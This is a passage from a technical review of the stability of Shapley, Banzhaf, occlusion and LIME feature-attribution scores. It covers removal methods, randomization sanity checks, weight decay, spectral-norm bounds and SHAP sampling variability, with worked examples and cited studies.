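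Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, worry that conditional removal could mislead an auditor, because it may still give a large score to a feature that the model doesn't use in compliance with a fairness rule. Their linear model of diabetes progression used three of ten features, but the other seven also got nonzero scores under conditional removal. Part of this may be an artefact of their estimate, which averaged over training patients who matched the kept values exactly. Few patients match on a continuous measurement, and if no value occurs twice, all features get equal scores whatever the model is. The objection doesn't depend on bad estimates, though, since Janzing and colleagues' example uses the exact distribution. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) states the general result that a variable the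 function doesn't depend on always gets a marginal Shapley score of zero but may get a nonzero conditional one.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, reply that a model's formula is the wrong thing to explain. When features constrain one another, many formulas produce the same outputs on all real data, and which one training finds is arbitrary. Conditional removal gives them all the same scores, which reflect the information in each feature. Marginal removal also depends on what the model does off the data manifold, where training has not constrained it. Changing a model off the manifold can even hide its reliance on a sensitive feature from baseline and marginal removal.

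Frye and colleagues also show, in a test where the right explanation is known, that marginal removal can give a wrong one. They generated points with 20 features that normally all sit near 0 or all near 1. In the outliers, the first five features sat near the opposite value from the rest. An outlier detector built from random trees classified every point correctly, so a good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the highest scores. With marginal removal, about a quarter of the explanations failed to do so when the data had little noise, and two thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional removal failed far less often. Marginal removal mixes values from different points, which creates new outliers and distorts the comparison. But Frye and colleagues knew the exact conditional distribution, which has to be learned in most real applications.

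In the equal-features example, no Shapley method can satisfy both sides. If models that agree on all real data must get the same scores, $\sigma(5x_1)$ and $\sigma(5x_2)$ must get the same scores. If unused features must also get zero, those scores must be (0, 0), which don't add up to the 0.49 that Shapley scores are meant to divide. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) offers a compromise that keeps the marginal approach but runs the model only on completed inputs that lie on the manifold. This method also has to split the credit when two features are always equal.

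Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know what would change this model's decision, so the scores should be true to the model. A biologist who uses a model to find genes that affect a disease cares about the disease, so the scores should be true to the data.

For the first case, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley score and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than the conditional one. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model the marginal score is exactly the change in output from setting a feature to its average. The result illustrates what marginal scores mean, but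 it isn't independent evidence that they help applicants. Paying off a debt may also change a real applicant's other features.

The gene experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to use only a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores. They then tried Elastic Net, a variant that spreads weight across correlated features, and found that even marginal scores then spread the credit. So a user who wants correlated features to share credit can partly achieve this through the choice of model.

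The dispute is still open. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* contrasts Janzing and colleagues' case for marginal removal with the opposite advice for risk management, where critics object that marginal removal can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. *Null importance* (2026) stresses that the meaning of a zero Shapley score depends entirely on which version one computes. Under marginal removal, a zero for debt suggests that the model's output doesn't respond to the debt entry, while under conditional removal it suggests that knowing the debt wouldn't help predict the output.

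### Randomizing the layers

Stable scores are no use if they stay the same for every model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed testing for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and comparing the scores with the originals after each step. Scores that hardly change even when nothing remains of what the network learned can't help anyone debug it. Plain gradients passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave nearly the same picture throughout.

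Lin and colleagues ran the check on removal-based scores for four networks. A small fully connected network predicted from 11 measurements whether a white wine had a quality rating above 6. The other three classified images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and Imagenette (larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes). They repeated the check with ten random seeds, or three for Imagenette, and computed the scores for each original network twice to see how much sampling alone changed them.

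On the wine network, the correlation between old and new removal-based scores fell to nearly zero once all the layers were random. For Integrated Gradients and Grad × Input (the gradient times the feature's value), it stayed around 0.5. On MNIST the removal-based correlations also fell as more layers became random, while those of the two gradient methods dropped only slightly. CIFAR-10 and Imagenette showed similar trends, although some correlations there were undefined because a randomized network gave every patch the same score.

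The paper presents this result as suggested by its bound, but an upper bound only permits it. Theorem 2 limits how far scores can move when the model changes a little. It doesn't require them to move when the model changes a lot. A method that scored every feature zero for every model would satisfy the theorem and fail the check, so the experiment adds evidence that the theorem can't provide.

The comparison with the gradient methods is less secure. Both methods multiply by the input, which randomization doesn't change, so the outline of a digit can survive in the scores. When Adebayo and colleagues compared absolute values, the rank correlations for these two methods stayed high, but when they kept the signs, the correlations fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that the same method can do well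 or badly depending on the task and the network, so a poor result doesn't prove that the method's scores don't depend on the model's parameters. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, treats sensitivity to the parameters as necessary for a correct explanation but not sufficient, so passing the test isn't conclusive either.

### Distillation, quantization and ensembles

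Lin and colleagues conclude from Theorem 2 that attribution scores should stay similar after accurate distillation or quantization. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one, and quantization rounds a model's weights to save memory. The conclusion holds if "accurate" means the worst-case gap between the two models is small. Engineers usually measure the average gap, and a small average gap is a much weaker condition.

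Suppose a distilled image classifier matches the original on 99% of images and differs by 0.9 on the remaining 1%. The average gap is only 0.009, but the bound in Theorem 2 uses the largest gap, 0.9. With 49 patches the factor $2\sqrt d$ is 14, so the theorem allows the scores to move by 12.6, close to the largest possible distance of 14 between two lists of 49 scores between −1 and 1. To guarantee a movement of at most 0.1, the largest gap would have to be about 0.007, which no finite set of test images can establish by itself.

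With conditional removal, a small average gap still gives a weaker guarantee. When an input is drawn from the data and some of its features are hidden and refilled from their conditional distribution, the completed input has the same distribution as the data. The average gap on completed inputs therefore equals the average gap on real ones, and each Shapley score changes by at most twice that gap on average, or 0.018 in the example. Individual images can still get very different scores. With baseline or marginal removal, there is no guarantee even on average unless someone also checks that the two models agree on the completed inputs.

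For quantization, the theorem can be far too strict because it requires a small gap at every possible input. If rounding turns $\sigma(5x_1 + 0.01x_2)$ into $\sigma(5x_1)$, the outputs differ by at most 0.0025 when both features are between −1 and 1. But at $x_1 = -1$ and $x_2 = 1000$, the original model gives 0.99 and the rounded one gives 0.01. If the inputs and their replacements all lie between −1 and 1, the general lemma lets one ignore everything outside that range, and the scores can change by at most 0.007. In a deep network, rounding errors can build up from layer to layer, so one has to bound the gap in the outputs rather than in the weights.

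The third remark concerns ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. Lin and colleagues point out that a model closer to the ideal one, which outputs the true probabilities, gets scores closer to the ideal model's scores. They add that averaging several models' scores is sometimes the same as scoring their average. The two are always the same when the scoring rule is a fixed weighted sum of predictions and the ensemble takes a plain average of the outputs. In the equal-features example, averaging $\sigma(5x_1)$ and $\sigma(5x_2)$ turns the baseline scores (0.49, 0) and (0, 0.49) into (0.25, 0.25), the same as under conditional removal.

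An ensemble's largest gap from the ideal model can't exceed the average of its members' largest gaps, so the ensemble's guarantee is at least as good as the members' average guarantee. It may be no better if all the members have the same error at the same input. Lin has since worked with Soham Gadgil and Lee on a different kind of ensemble. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, their 2025 preprint, combines networks that break a model's internal activity into simpler components.

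### Curves for a whole dataset

*On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) extends the results from single predictions to curves that describe a feature's effect across a dataset. A partial dependence curve shows the average prediction when one feature takes a given value and the others vary as they do in the data. Each point is a prediction under marginal removal with a single feature kept, so the curves of two models are never further apart than the largest gap between the models' outputs. For the conditional version of the curve, only gaps on the data manifold matter. Neither bound has a factor of $2\sqrt d$, because each point is one prediction rather than a list of scores.

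Accumulated local effects are an alternative for correlated features. They average the slope of the prediction at each value of the feature, over realistic values of the others, and add up these averages along the feature's range. The curves for two models differ by at most the distance along that range times the largest gap between the models' slopes. Two models can have almost the same outputs and very different slopes, since a fine ripple barely changes the output but can be steep. A small gap in the outputs therefore doesn't guarantee similar curves or similar gradient attributions.

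Baniecki and colleagues also ran a version of the randomization check on networks for six tabular datasets, including credit, income and heart disease. They added random noise to the weights layer by layer, starting from the output, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The partial dependence and conditional curves clearly changed. The accumulated local effects changed much less on many datasets, which they count as failing the check. These results fit the earlier contrast between removal and gradient scores, but the test adds noise to the trained weights instead of replacing them, so some of what the networks learned may have survived.

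## Choosing the method and training the model for steadier scores

Conditional removal has a weaker guarantee than baseline or marginal removal when the input changes, and a stronger one when the model changes. In the earlier examples, it loosened the guarantee for input changes by at most 41% but gave two equivalent models identical scores. So it looks attractive to a lender who retrains often, or to an auditor who suspects that someone has altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. It is less useful to someone who only compares similar applicants under one fixed model.

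The drawback is that someone has to estimate the conditional distribution. For the wine data, Lin and colleagues trained a second neural network to generate the replacement values. For images they used only baseline removal, because the alternatives take a lot of computation. Theorem 2 doesn't cover one risk of using a second network, because it assumes that both models get the same replacement values. If the lender retrains the generator along with the model, the scores may change even if no prediction does. Using one generator for both models avoids this, as long as the data haven't shifted so far that the old generator no longer fits them.

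### The scoring rule

Theorems 1 and 2 have the same factor, $2\sqrt d$, for Shapley, Banzhaf and occlusion scores, so they don't help a user choose among them. Lin, Covert and Lee make a finer comparison by treating each scoring rule as a matrix. Put the $2^d$ predictions on feature sets in one long list $v$. The scores are then

$$\phi = A v$$

where $A$ has a row for each feature and a column for each feature set. In the lender's two-feature example, $v$ is (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.8), for nothing known, the missed payment alone, the high debt alone, and both. The matrices for occlusion and the Shapley value are

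$$A_{\text{occ}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -1 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_{\text{Shap}} = \frac12 \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & -1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and they give the same scores as before, (0.6, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.3).

The spectral norm of $A$, written $\|A\|_2$, is the largest factor by which the matrix can multiply the straight-line (Euclidean) length of a vector. If the predictions change from $v$ to $v'$, the scores change by at most $\|A\|_2$ times the length of $v - v'$, so a small norm makes the scores steadier.

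| Scoring rule | Spectral norm | 2 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | $\sqrt{d+1}$ | 1.73 | 3.3 |
| Shapley | $\sqrt{2/d}$ | 1 | 0.45 |
| RISE | $\sqrt{(d+1)/2^d}$ | 0.87 | 0.10 |
| Banzhaf | $1/2^{d/2-1}$ | 1 | 0.0625 |

The differences matter most when each prediction has its own random error, because averaging many predictions makes the errors cancel. Suppose there are ten features and every prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05. By the formulas above, the error in a single score has a standard deviation of about 0.07 for occlusion, 0.011 for the Shapley value and 0.003 for the Banzhaf value.

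A rule that scored every feature zero would have a norm of zero, so a fair comparison needs some conditions. Lin and colleagues require each feature's score to lie between the smallest and largest changes the feature makes to the prediction when it joins a set. Among rules that also give equal scores to features with equal effects, the Banzhaf value has the smallest norm and occlusion has the largest. Among rules whose scores instead add up to the total change in the prediction, the Shapley value has the smallest norm, and a rule that reveals features in one fixed order has the largest, just under 2.

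No rule in the Shapley value's class has a smaller norm than the Shapley value. Each rule in the class takes a weighted average over the orders in which features can be revealed. Relabelling the features changes the weights but not the norm. Averaging a rule over all possible relabellings gives every order the same weight, which produces the Shapley value. The norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms, which here equals the original rule's norm.

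The table also implies a better guarantee for the Banzhaf value than the theorems state. If no prediction moves by more than $\varepsilon$, the whole list of $2^d$ predictions moves by at most $2^{d/2}\varepsilon$. Multiplying by the Banzhaf norm gives

$$\frac{1}{2^{d/2-1}} \cdot 2^{d/2}\,\varepsilon = 2\varepsilon$$

so the factor $2\sqrt d$ in both theorems can drop to 2. For an image with 49 patches, that is 2 instead of 14. The same step improves the Shapley bound only for six features or fewer. With four features, the factor falls from 4 to 2.83. For occlusion it doesn't help at all.

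Lin and colleagues conclude that the stability of meaningful scores "in some sense reduces to model robustness", because the scoring rule's factor has a lower limit. The Banzhaf result weakens that conclusion, since the choice of rule can improve the guarantee by a factor of $\sqrt d$.

But some of the Banzhaf value's steadiness comes from giving smaller scores. Suppose a model outputs 1 when all ten features are present and 0 when any is missing. Each feature then gets 1 from occlusion, 0.1 from the Shapley value and about 0.002 from the Banzhaf value, because adding it changes the output for only one of the 512 possible sets of other features. Scores that small can't change much, but they also obscure how removing any single feature would drop the output from 1 to 0.

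LIME's default settings put it close to the Banzhaf value. LIME weights each feature set by

$$w(S) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{|S|/d}\big)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

with $\sigma^2$ equal to 0.25 for images, 25 for text and $0.75\sqrt d$ for tables. A very large $\sigma^2$ makes the weights equal, which gives the Banzhaf value, while a very small one leads to occlusion. Even the image setting gives a set with half the features a weight of 0.71, and most sets have about half the features. Lin, Covert and Lee computed the matrices for 10 to 25 features and found almost no difference between default LIME and the Banzhaf value. This makes it less likely that LIME's weights caused the instability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola observed.

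### Evidence from valuing training data

The best tests of the Banzhaf value come from a related problem, scoring training examples by how much they improve a model. The accuracy of a model trained on a subset of the examples replaces the prediction on a feature set. Training involves chance, so this accuracy varies from run to run. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, scored 20 CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in the random seeds for training. Rankings from different runs were almost unrelated for both leave-one-out and Shapley scores, with average rank correlations of about 0.001 and 0.038 respectively.

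Wang and Jia avoid the problem of small scores by looking only at rankings. They define a rule's safety margin as the smallest change in the accuracies that can reverse the order of two examples that originally differed by at least a fixed average amount at every subset size. They prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest margin of any symmetric rule, and that its advantage over the Shapley value and leave-one-out grows exponentially with the number of examples.

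The result may not fully apply to feature scores, because training noise changes each subset's accuracy separately, while a change in an input tends to shift the predictions on many feature sets together.

Later evidence mostly favours the Banzhaf value too. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) ranked the training examples in eight datasets using accuracy as the performance measure, then again using the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall. The two rankings were more closely correlated for the Banzhaf value than for the Shapley value on seven of the datasets. On a credit dataset, for example, the rank correlation was 0.87 for the Banzhaf value and −0.47 for the Shapley value. On the eighth dataset, POL, the correlation was 0.40 for the Banzhaf value and 0.67 for the Shapley value.

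Tamine and colleagues attribute the advantage to subset size. The Banzhaf value puts most of its weight on subsets with about half the examples. On the Titanic passenger data, the two performance measures agreed best at those sizes, and the Banzhaf value did much better than the Shapley value. On a breast cancer dataset, the measures agreed about equally well at all sizes, and the choice of rule hardly mattered. The Banzhaf value could therefore do worse than other rules when the measures agree better at other sizes, though that may not be what happened on POL.

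### Training with weight decay

Unlike those two choices, weight decay changes the model itself. It adds a penalty during training that grows with the squares of the network's weights. Each layer of a network can stretch the distance between two inputs by a factor of at most its spectral norm, and common activation functions don't stretch it further. The network's Lipschitz constant $L$ is therefore at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. A layer's spectral norm is no larger than the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and the penalty pushes that sum down. If training with the penalty made every weight in a four-layer network 10% smaller, this limit on $L$ would fall by about a third, since $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$.

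Lin and colleagues used four datasets to test whether weight decay makes scores steadier. They trained networks with different amounts of weight decay, added random changes of fixed sizes to the test inputs, and measured how far the scores moved.

| Dataset | Network | Weight decay | Inputs explained | Changes per input and size | Sizes of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | Fully connected | 0 to 0.01 | 500 | 10 | 0.1 to 2 |
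| MNIST | Convolutional | 0 to 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 to 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.0075 to 0.075 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 to 2 |
| Imagenette | ResNet-50 | 0.005 to 0.05 | 100 | 5 | 50 to 400 |

For the wine data, Lin, Covert and Lee computed the scores from all 2,048 feature sets with each of the three removal methods. For the images, they scored square patches and estimated most scores from 10,000 or 20,000 random feature sets.

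On the wine and MNIST data, the Shapley scores moved less as weight decay increased, for every removal method and size of change tested. Occlusion, Banzhaf, RISE and LIME scores behaved similarly. The trend was the same on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette for the three rules tested there, occlusion, RISE and Shapley. Large weight decay could reduce test accuracy on Imagenette, though accuracy hardly varied with weight decay on the other three datasets. Increasing the decay therefore makes sense only while accuracy on held-out data stays acceptable.

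Weight decay could reduce the distance between two lists of scores just by flattening the predictions and shrinking the scores. If all the scores halved, the distance would halve too, but the explanations would be no more consistent. Lin, Covert and Lee therefore also measured similarity with Pearson and Spearman correlations, which don't change when all the scores shrink by the same factor. These correlations also improved with weight decay on the wine and MNIST data, so shrinkage can't explain the whole effect there. For CIFAR-10 and Imagenette they report only distances, so shrinkage might explain the whole effect.

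The experiments also don't measure $L$ for any of the networks. They show that weight decay steadied the scores, as the theory predicts, but not how much of the improvement came from a lower $L$. Lin and colleagues expect other training methods that limit $L$ to have a similar effect, but they did not test any.

### How many samples, and how many runs

Random sampling can undo some of this steadiness. The earlier figure of about 3,000 samples per feature set, which keeps the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, assumes outputs can fall anywhere between −1 and 1. A probability ranges only from 0 to 1, so it needs a quarter as many samples, about 740. Users often draw far fewer. With 100 samples, the error in a probability is only guaranteed to stay within about 0.14 at the same confidence. The typical error is smaller than this worst case, but the gap between two features' scores may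 be smaller still.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much this matters by running SHAP five times on the same model and input. Each run filled in missing features from a new draw of 100 rows of data, a number common in SHAP's own tutorials. In one example, a model refused a loan with high confidence, and the top three reasons from two of the runs had no feature in common. One run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while the other listed savings, the checking account and credit history.

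How often the top feature changed between runs depended on the data. With a transformer network on Give Me Some Credit, a large credit dataset, two runs disagreed about the most important feature in 42.9% of comparisons. On two smaller datasets, the usual top feature kept its place in 96–97% of runs. Using a method that picks more representative background rows reduced the disagreement on the large dataset, but only to 32.0%.

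The straight-line distance between the score lists almost never exceeded the reference value that Hwang and colleagues derived from random scores. Theorem 1 bounds the same kind of distance, so its bound can hold even when the ranking of features changes. If two features score 0.051 and 0.050, a change of 0.002 can swap them. On Give Me Some Credit, the rankings for confident predictions were sometimes less stable than those for uncertain ones. A confident model's output may change little when the input changes, as the flat end of the logistic curve suggests, but the feature scores can also be so small and close together that sampling noise reorders them.

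A popular remedy is to replace the background data with a few cluster averages found by K-means. This made repeated runs agree much better, but often on different scores from those that the full training data gave. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than the study's threshold in 89% of comparisons, against 6% with randomly drawn rows. The cluster averages supply different replacement values, so the scores may be exact for those values without matching the full-data scores.

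Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the scores vary. One run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower, so five runs for one disputed decision would take less than a minute. They also retrained the models with new seeds. Retraining usually changed the scores more than rerunning SHAP did on the smaller datasets, and less on the larger ones. They could not control every source of randomness inside SHAP, so the new background rows may not account for all the differences between runs.

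### Steady scores that mislead

Steady scores aren't necessarily informative. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* proposes a stability index on which SHAP did worse than measures of how strongly a feature and the output depend on each other across a whole dataset. But those measures give no scores for individual inputs. The paper therefore presents the index as a complement to tests of whether explanations are correct.

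A sharper objection is that the Shapley value can mislead even for a smooth model. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, start from a small table like this one, where each combination of the two features is equally likely:

| First feature | Second feature | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
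| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1, and only a change in the first feature can alter it. The average prediction is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with the first feature known, 1.25 with the second known and 1 with both known. The first feature therefore adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and subtracts 0.25 if it is revealed second, yielding a Shapley score of 0 even though it is the only feature that can change the prediction on its own. The second feature adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so its score is 0.25.

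Létoffé and colleagues then build a continuous model, with features between 0 and 2, that has a finite Lipschitz constant and the same four averages. Theorem 1 applies to this model, so inputs close to (1, 1) get similar scores, but those scores are just as misleading. Conditional removal wouldn't help, because the features are independent and it therefore gives the same results as marginal removal. The Banzhaf value wouldn't help either, because it equals the Shapley value when there are two features. Occlusion is the least steady rule by spectral norm, but it identifies the right feature in this case, with scores of −0.25 and 0.

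Many users would take a Shapley score of zero to mean that the feature had no influence, and here that would be wrong. Someone defending SHAP could still say the arithmetic is right, because the score measures how much learning a feature's value changes the expected prediction, not whether the feature determines it. Learning that the second feature is 1 raises the expected prediction from 0.75 to 1.25.

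It is also unclear how often ordinary training produces such cases. Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that critics could call their group's earlier examples artificial, and respond by constructing unlimited families of examples, including models that can be differentiated any number of times. These constructions show only that the problem isn't confined to a few odd functions.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) restate the argument in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, blaming the averages rather than Shapley's formula. They propose "corrected SHAP scores", which keep the formula but replace the average prediction with a value based on logic. One such value is 1 for a feature set that guarantees the prediction and 0 for any other set. Using this value in the example above would give the first feature a score of 1 and the second 0, as they want.

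But an all-or-nothing value can bring back instability. Suppose a set of features counts as guaranteeing the prediction if the other features can't move the prediction by more than 0.05. A tiny change in the input could raise the largest possible movement from 0.049 to 0.051. The first feature alone would then no longer guarantee the prediction, and the scores could jump from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), no matter how small the model's Lipschitz constant is.
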